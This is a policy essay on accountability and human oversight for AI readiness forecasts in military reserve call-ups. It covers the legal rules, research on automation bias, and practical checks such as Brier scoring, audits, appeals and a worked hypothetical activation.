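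More signatures alone would not fix this. Suppose four people could each have caught the error. If each checks half the time, independently of the others, all four miss it about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). But if each assumes the other three are checking, and so checks only one time in ten, all four miss it about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), more often than a single person who checks half the time.

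The courts are unlikely to settle who was at fault. Under a 1950 Supreme Court rule, service members generally cannot sue the federal government for injuries arising from their service. A 1988 decision also protects contractors from some design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the product met them. That case concerned a helicopter, and it is unclear how a court would apply the decision to a forecast.

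### Which AI rules cover readiness tools?

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military autonomy does not cover models that support mobilisation decisions. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. According to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, its central category is weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive lists several exclusions, such as unarmed drones, mines and systems for cyber operations. Decision support is not on that list, but it needs no exclusion because a program that ranks battalions is not a weapon.

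In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo about targeting, Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this as a serious omission. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive and name an accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That would close the gap in targeting, but a readiness forecast neither generates targets nor recommends lethal force. Even if the Pentagon adopted their proposal in full, nobody would have to take responsibility for the transport battalion's 85 per cent forecast.

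Other recent American measures might help indirectly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The team had not finished the framework when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo. It could improve the testing of readiness tools, depending on which models it covers. The January 2026 memo on the Advana data platform concerns the quality of the records rather than the model.

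An earlier presidential memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered AI in national security systems and aimed to protect civil rights and privacy. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it, so the memorandum would be a weak basis for a complaint today.

Four other sets of rules from outside the Pentagon are worth comparing. The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in 2021. In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, and the European Union adopted its AI Act.

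| Rules | Legal force | Cover readiness tools? | Most relevant duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | No, only weapon systems | None for these tools |
| Political Declaration | Not legally binding | Yes, as military AI | Train people who use or approve AI to understand its limits |
| NATO principles | Political commitment by members | Yes, as AI in defence | Keep clear human responsibility and make AI traceable |
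| JSP 936 | Binding policy within the ministry, but not a statute | Yes, as AI in defence | Appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess its ethical risks |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | No, if the use is exclusively military | None for these tools |

The Political Declaration addresses over-reliance most directly. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision on training, which covers everybody who might "use or approve the use" of military AI and names automation bias as a risk to reduce. It would therefore apply to generals as well as planners. A state that trained only its planners would break a political commitment, but the Declaration is not legally binding, so a reservist could not enforce it in court.

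JSP 936 has more practical force because British officials have to follow it. An inquiry could question a senior officer with responsibility for AI about a faulty forecast. But the policy is an internal instruction, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion matters most for personnel tools. The Act treats many civilian systems for recruiting, promoting or assigning workers as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. A similar system used exclusively for military purposes is exempt. An army might still benefit from these requirements if it buys a product that the supplier also sells to civilian employers, because the supplier has to meet the requirements for those employers anyway. If a civilian agency later used the army's tool to assign flood-relief volunteers,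 the exclusion would not cover that use.

### What can a wrongly classified person do?

Suppose the software misses a heart condition in one of the battalion's mechanics, and she is called up as deployable. She can first tell the doctor at the processing centre. If nobody listens, she needs a legal right to correct the record or challenge the decision.

The 2020 and 2023 presidential orders will not help her, because both state that they create no right that anybody can enforce in court against the United States. The Privacy Act of 1974 is more useful, because it generally lets Americans see and correct federal records about themselves and requires agencies to keep records accurate enough for fair decisions. She can also sue under it, but she can win damages only if the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully. The government can withhold classified material, which might include details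 of a readiness model.

American courts have generally allowed people to use the Act to correct facts rather than to dispute an official's judgement. The mechanic could get a missing diagnosis added to her file, but she would find it much harder to correct an estimate that she has a 90 per cent chance of being deployable, because the estimate may be a reasonable calculation from the wrong facts. Adding the diagnosis should change the estimate, but only if somebody runs the model again.

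She may also be mobilised long before a challenge is decided. The services should give reservists at least 30 days' notice where practicable, with a goal of 90, but the Secretary of Defense can shorten the notice period in a war or national emergency. The boards that correct military records have a legal target of deciding most cases within ten months. By then she could be nearly halfway through a 24-month mobilisation.

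European data-protection law offers more protection on paper. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see and correct their data. It also generally protects them from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a call-up. The German credit agency SCHUFA used software to score how likely people were to repay a loan. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender made the final choice. By the same reasoning, a deployability score might count as the decision even if an officer signs the order.

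The mechanic may be unable to make that argument, because the GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law, and national security is the main example. Member states can also restrict the rights it gives people when this is necessary and proportionate for defence. Some apply similar protections to their armed forces through national law, so whether she could make the argument would depend on where she lived and on whether a court treated a personnel database as a matter of national security or as ordinary administration.

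Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exemption for national security and defence that lets the Ministry of Defence set aside most individual rights, including the right to correction and the safeguards on automated decisions, where defence purposes require it. The ministry should have a reason in each case. It might easily justify not telling a reservist which units it plans to send first, but it would have more trouble explaining why national defence requires leaving an error in her medical record uncorrected.

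### Is it enough that a person decides?

One view is that existing command responsibility is sufficient. Commanders have always relied on staff work they could not check themselves. In 1990 the officials who called up the National Guard brigades relied on readiness reports that were badly wrong, and nobody needed a new theory of responsibility to say who had made the decision. A general who knows she will answer for the result also has a good reason to ask where the estimate came from, and she might ask fewer questions if she could share the blame with a developer.

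Kahn and colleagues lean towards this view, since they argue that critics often blame the software for human error. On their account, much of the responsibility here would belong to whoever told planners to use green battalions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways take the opposite view of AI in targeting, arguing that such systems shape the options before a person sees them and that officers under time pressure have difficulty verifying the recommendations independently. This fits the general's position well. Her approval was a real decision, but the software had largely written the list she was approving. She could reject the transport battalion, but she could not choose the better one in the next state because the plan did not mention it.

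The two sides disagree mainly about what a signature proves, which depends on whether the signer could have found the error. The planner could have found it with one telephone call to the battalion. The general could have found it only if the briefing had given the age of the records, or if she had thought to ask. The president had no realistic chance, and nobody would expect him to check a certificate. Command responsibility therefore works reasonably well for the choice of battalion but poorly for the forecast. Whoever certifies a forecast needs the power to stop people using it, as well as access to the model and the records.

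The general also bears some blame. She accepted a process that gave her one line to read and one hour to decide, and she could have demanded more before the crisis. Excusing her because the software was opaque would remove her reason to demand more.

The US government's personnel agency, OPM, has addressed the same problem in civilian hiring. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that OPM does not think human review automatically makes a use of AI less risky. If an official independently reviewed the supporting data, evaluated the reasoning and adopted the result, OPM generally accepts that the AI output was not a principal basis for the decision. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* gives job applicants no enforceable rights and does not govern mobilisation, but its test is stricter than only requiring a signature.

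A planner who opened the battalion's file and questioned the forecast would pass OPM's test, but a general who read only one line would not. Applying the test to hundreds of units could delay a mobilisation by days, and a government might reasonably decide that it could not wait. The model's output would then be a principal basis for the call-up, and the government would need to have decided in advance who is accountable for the model.

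## Which checks keep human judgement effective?

Anyone who approves a call-up should first have a real chance to find any errors in it. Armies can provide that chance in several ways, some of which take only minutes. Most of the evidence on whether these methods work comes from hospitals, offices and laboratories, and none of the experiments below involved a readiness forecast.

### Is it enough to warn people?

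The easiest check to add is a warning. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of warning on 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, who played personnel managers. Participants used a mock AI dashboard to select people for jobs, which is closer to readiness work than identifying aircraft. For each of two posts, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' files.

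One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| Average result | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
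| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors made people open nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first post, but it did not significantly improve their choices. The warned group rated their decisions higher than the control group rated theirs. An officer given a similar warning could become more confident in a wrong forecast because she had spent longer looking at it. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

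The task was rather easy. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so even a useful warning could have raised scores only a little. People who opened more files tended to choose better, but this may be because conscientious people do both. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment by an overlapping team, in which neither kind of message changed the link between how widely people searched and how well they chose.

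Older research that Kupfer and colleagues cite is more encouraging. In one flight simulation, holding people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Other studies suggest that people perform better when they must answer for how they reached a decision rather than for its outcome. Asking military planners which records they opened might therefore help more than reminding them that the decision is theirs. Requiring a second person to sign off may not reduce this bias, since two-person crews in another flight simulation were as prone to it as people working alone.

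In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total and concluded that accountability lacks support as a remedy for automation bias. They think designers should make checking easier instead. Only five of the studies concerned national security, while eleven concerned healthcare.

### When oversight makes a bad tool look safe

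Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable anyway. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility by blaming the operator. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar doubt about current American rules for AI in government.

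Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A classified readiness model could not go through a fully public review, but congressional committees could conduct part of the review in closed session.

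In 2025, CSET recommended that commanders who already have the software decide in advance when, where and in what context staff may use it, and that operators train on its limits. Units would regularly renew their certification and share performance figures with analysts. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer to record the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as safety officers already report accidents.

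An army could start on these practical steps this year. But Green's objection applies to them too, because an officer who has passed a course and earned a certificate may still miss a wrong forecast. The AI officer may also work for the commander whose mistakes he is supposed to report.

An army can answer Green's objection only by measuring how well its oversight works. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in a system and pointing them out to users who miss them. Suppose an exercise includes 20 false forecasts among 200, and the staff catch six. The true catch rate is probably between about 15 and 52 per cent, so the army should not count on its planners to make up for a weak model. Missing a planted error may also teach more than a briefing does, since in experiments on process control, people who had met system failures in training relied on the system less. The organisers should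 also count how many correct forecasts the staff reject, in case the training has only made them suspicious of everything. They should never plant errors during a real mobilisation, when somebody might act on one.

### Trying out the forecasts first

Before planners rely on a model, an army can run it alongside existing practice. Each month the model produces its forecasts and an analyst locks them away, while planners carry on with reports and telephone calls. Once the outcomes are known, the analyst checks whether the model was less accurate than the staff it is meant to help. Locking the forecasts away stops commanders from acting on them, which would change the outcomes and spoil the comparison. The drawbacks are several months of duplicated work and, if the model is good, a delay in using it.

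The analyst needs a fair way to score probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Suppose the model and the planners each forecast whether three battalions will be ready, and only the second turns out not to be:

| Battalion | Outcome | Model's forecast | Squared gap | Planners' forecast | Squared gap |
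|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

The model scores (0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16) ÷ 3, or 0.33, and the planners score 0.13. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the model. One confident mistake accounts for 0.81 of the model's 0.98 total penalty. Three battalions are far too few to support a conclusion, and the next three could reverse the result.

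The score is useful because nobody can improve it on average by shading a forecast. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

q × (1 − f)² + (1 − q) × f² = (f − q)² + q × (1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which disappears when f equals q. The second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Scores are therefore comparable only when both sides forecast the same events. A model that scores 0.05 on units that are nearly always ready may be less skilful than one that scores 0.20 on difficult cases.

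A call-up exercise without notice is the nearest available test of how a model will perform in a mobilisation, which a good peacetime score does not show. An inspector picks a unit and orders it to report. Planners have already recorded their own forecast and the model's forecast of how many people will arrive by the deadline and how many of those will be deployable. Doctors and clerks then check everyone who arrives. Staff have no time to tidy the records first, so the exercise tests the data as well as the forecasts.

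Estonia's snap exercises show that a state can test a call-up with thousands of people, though Estonia has not publicly used them to test an AI model. Calling up 500 reservists for two days takes 1,000 person-days from their civilian jobs and may annoy employers whose goodwill the army needs. A neighbouring state could also mistake a large exercise for a real mobilisation. Each exercise provides only one observation of a call-up.

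### At the planner's desk

Several checks apply while staff are choosing units. In the first, the planner commits to an estimate before she sees any advice, as in the West Point experiment. The software shows its forecast only after she has read a battalion's records and written down her estimate. This protects her from anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgements towards it.

The evidence for having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is good but not one-sided. In one study that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw an AI's suggestion before judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, about nutrition, methods that made people engage before accepting an answer, such as deciding first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations or displays of uncertainty did. The participants liked these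 methods less because they were harder work. But in tests of doctors reading heart traces and scans, seeing the AI's answer first improved their overall accuracy, although it misled them more when the AI was wrong. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own answer, and sometimes trusted the AI too much because it had agreed with them.

Making their own judgement first may also affect how people feel about the work. Kupfer and colleagues report that in a personnel-selection experiment with 122 participants (Langer, König and Busch, 2020), people who received the ranking before looking at the candidates were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own ability.

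A sensible compromise is for the planner to keep both her own estimate and the model's, and to investigate when they differ widely. If she writes 0.60 and the model shows 0.85, one estimate probably reflects information that the other does not. At ten minutes a unit, six candidates would take her an hour. She could not do this for hundreds of units, so she should keep to a shortlist and a few units picked at random.

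The second check is to replace the green square with a range and the age of the data. The screen might show "85 per cent, plausible range 55 to 90, certificates last checked 23 days ago". The date would reveal stale records, such as the transport battalion's, and adding it takes almost no work. An accurate range takes more work, because the developers first have to measure how often the records are wrong.

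The evidence for such displays is weak. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often increased people's trust in AI without helping them spot its mistakes. Kupfer and colleagues gave half their participants a single score for each applicant and the other half three separate ratings, and both groups chose equally well. They still advise against highly condensed data, which goes further than this result supports. A range is probably most useful when it triggers an action. For example, a rule could require somebody to call the battalion if the range crosses the boundary for C-2.

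In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose deliberately building in this kind of friction. One of their tools presents "defeaters", the philosophical term for facts that would undermine a reason for believing something. A readiness tool could show the planner that its forecast fails if more than two certificates have lapsed, so that she knows what to ask about.

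The third check is a log of what officers did with each forecast, including the ones they accepted. A count of overrides alone, like the one Congress receives, can be very misleading. Suppose planners receive 200 recommendations:

| | Software was right | Software was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner accepted | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Planner overrode | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

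In the full table, human review reduced the number of mistakes only from 46 to 42. Of the planners' 40 overrides, 22 corrected a mistake and 18 introduced one by overruling correct advice. The planners also let 24 mistakes through. Green, who wants agencies to track overrides, warns that overrides can make results worse.

The bottom row is hard to fill in because a battalion that the planner rejects usually stays at home, so nobody finds out whether it was ready. Inspectors would have to visit some of the rejected units. The log also takes time, and officers who have to justify 200 acceptances will soon paste the same sentence into each entry. One line naming the record they checked would be harder to fake and easier to audit.

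### Checks from outside the staff

An independent auditor can look for errors that everyone inside the organisation shares. The auditor checks the people and equipment in a random sample of units against the records, and checks earlier forecasts against what happened. The auditor should also read the log and ask who chose the colour boundaries. GAO's work on the National Guard brigades, which involved no AI, shows how much an outside review can reveal. Such a review needs people with security clearances and is too slow to stop a wrong activation this week. CSET's proposed AI officers could supply incident records but could not replace the auditor, because they belong to the units being audited.

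Reservists know facts about their own lives that auditors won't find, so they need a quick way to object. Each notice should include a telephone number and the main facts behind the decision. An appeals officer outside the planning staff should answer within 48 hours. If a document supports the claim, the officer should be able to postpone the reporting date, correct the record and order a new forecast. Otherwise, the reservist should report as ordered while the appeal continues.

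If the state called up 100,000 people and 2 per cent appealed, reviewing each appeal for half an hour would take 1,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 25 officers. Some people would appeal only to gain time. An app like Ukraine's Reserve+ could make small corrections easier. Green points out that appeals also have limits. In a call-up, an unfit reservist who wants to go has no reason to appeal if a model clears her.

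### Planning with the AI switched off

Staff who use a forecast every day may forget how to manage without it. Romeo and Conti mention this risk for radiologists who read mammograms. When an AI gave wrong scores, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Experience gave some protection, but young radiologists might never acquire it if the AI did the reading for them. Planners could also fail to gain experience if they never had to work out from the records which battalion would be ready.

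The remedy is to plan regularly without the system. For example, a staff could choose units for a mock activation once a quarter using paper lists, telephones and the commanders' remarks, then compare its choice and speed with the usual method. This would reveal lost skills, missing telephone numbers and tasks that only the software can now do. It takes each staff a few days a year.

The *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, or WARP Act, is a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican. It would require the Secretary of Defense to begin assessing, by 1 August 2027, how AI affects the skills that military personnel need to keep. A senior official would lead the assessment and identify the jobs in which skills fade most easily and take longest to recover.

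The research would have to measure people's performance before they start using AI, during routine use, and when the AI is removed or unavailable. It would also have to measure how long they take to return to their original standard. The measurement before adoption is the most urgent, because nobody can take it once planners are already using the tool.

The bill's definition of an AI-enabled system includes decision support tools, so it could cover readiness forecasts, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. But the bill's emphasis on "warfighter skills" might lead officials to study pilots and gunners first. The lead official would have to coordinate, where appropriate, with several offices, including that of the Assistant Secretary for Readiness. That office is delivering predictive dashboards, so it would be helping to assess its own tools.

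Congress would receive a first report within one year of the bill becoming law and a report on the long-term studies within three years. A briefing would follow each report within 90 days. The schedule could leave little time for the assessment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Pentagon could wait until August to start the assessment and would then have five months before the first report was due.

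The two senators introduced the WARP Act on 4 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It was still there in late July, according to BillTrack50's *WARP Act of 2026* (2026). Congress often passes small defence bills by adding their text to the annual defence authorisation act, and the committee had sent its version of that act for fiscal 2027 to the full Senate on 15 June. The WARP Act's deadlines are not binding unless its text becomes law, either on its own or as part of the authorisation act. Kelly also introduced a companion bill on human responsibility, but it deals with autonomous weapons, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*.

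### Do the checks take too long?

Shadow running, exercises, audits and practice without the system all take place before a crisis, so they require money and staff time but do not use up time in an emergency. Only the checks at the planner's desk and appeals take time during a crisis, and commanders may object that these delay the response to an enemy.

A commander can weigh the delay from a check against the time a mistake would lose. Suppose replacing an unready battalion at the port would take five days, or 120 hours, and a telephone check delays the order by one hour. If time is all that matters, the check is worth making when the chance of finding an error that would change the decision is above 1 in 120, or about 0.8 per cent. Few armies could claim that their records are accurate enough to put the chance below that. If the hour's delay would make the battalion miss a ship and lose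 72 hours, the chance would have to exceed 60 per cent, so the commander should send the battalion and check while it is on the road.

Many reserve activations leave days for a decision, since American reservists should normally get at least 30 days' notice. In that time, the planner can make her own estimates, have the shortlisted battalions check their files and ask a colleague to repeat the choice. When she has only hours, she can still ring the battalions she intends to select. Three officers can make three 20-minute calls at the same time. These calls will miss good battalions that the software wrongly marked amber, but that does less harm than sending a bad one.

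Haste also makes people rely more on the software. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, participants who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion were more strongly influenced by it, while those who had more time to look beforehand trusted their own judgement more. Green told the Financial Times in February 2025 that human overseers are "on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School (2025). An army should therefore decide in peacetime which activations count as urgent and who may skip a check, because otherwise every activation will be treated as urgent.

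### One activation, step by step

In a hypothetical case, the Army needs one reserve transport battalion at the port by day 30, and a general has three days to choose it.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | Certifying official | Signs that staff may use the model for 30-day forecasts of transport units, and can withdraw it |
| Day 1, morning | Planner | Estimates the chance that each of six battalions will reach C-2, then opens the forecasts |
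| Day 1, afternoon | Battalion commander | Has the staff check every critical post against the certificates, and signs the count |
| Day 2, morning | Personnel clerk and model analyst | The clerk corrects the records and the analyst runs the model again |
| Day 2, afternoon | Second officer | Chooses from the same six without seeing the planner's choice, and rings one amber battalion at random |
| Day 3 | General | Reads half a page with the range, the oldest record, the checks made and the best alternative, then decides and gives a reason |
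| Day 3 | Army official | Confirms the legal power, the limits and the personal factors, then signs the order |
| From the first notice | Appeals officer | Answers within 48 hours and can postpone a reporting date |
| Day 30 and after | Outside auditor | Inspects the chosen battalion and the rejected ones, and scores the forecasts |

The planner gives the transport battalion a 0.60 chance because its commander's remarks mention a backlog in the personnel office. The model's estimate is 0.85. The gap of 0.25 exceeds the 0.15 that the certifying official set as the trigger for a call, so she phones the battalion. Its staff spend three hours checking the files and find the four lapsed certificates, which leave the battalion with 43 qualified people, two fewer than C-2 requires.

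Two of the four mechanics could still renew their certificates in time, so the new forecast is 0.20 rather than zero. The second officer has independently chosen the battalion in the next state. The general agrees, and records that she rejected the first battalion because of its mechanics' certificates. This has taken about six hours of staff time. One mechanic in the chosen battalion then appeals because of a heart condition missing from her military file. The appeals officer postpones her reporting date, and a doctor confirms the diagnosis.

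If the general had only three hours, the planner would make an estimate for only the battalion at the top of her list, and ring only that battalion. She would ask its staff to check the mechanics' certificates first, because mechanics are in the shortest supply. The second officer's review would have to wait until after the order. If the system were down, she would work from the paper list the staff had used when they last practised without the system.

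On day 30 the auditor visits the transport battalion, although it never left its home station. Only one mechanic has renewed a certificate, so the battalion has 44 qualified people and is still at C-3. The model's original forecast scores 0.72, the planner's estimate 0.36 and the corrected forecast 0.04. The auditor logs all three scores so that the correction does not hide the model's original error.
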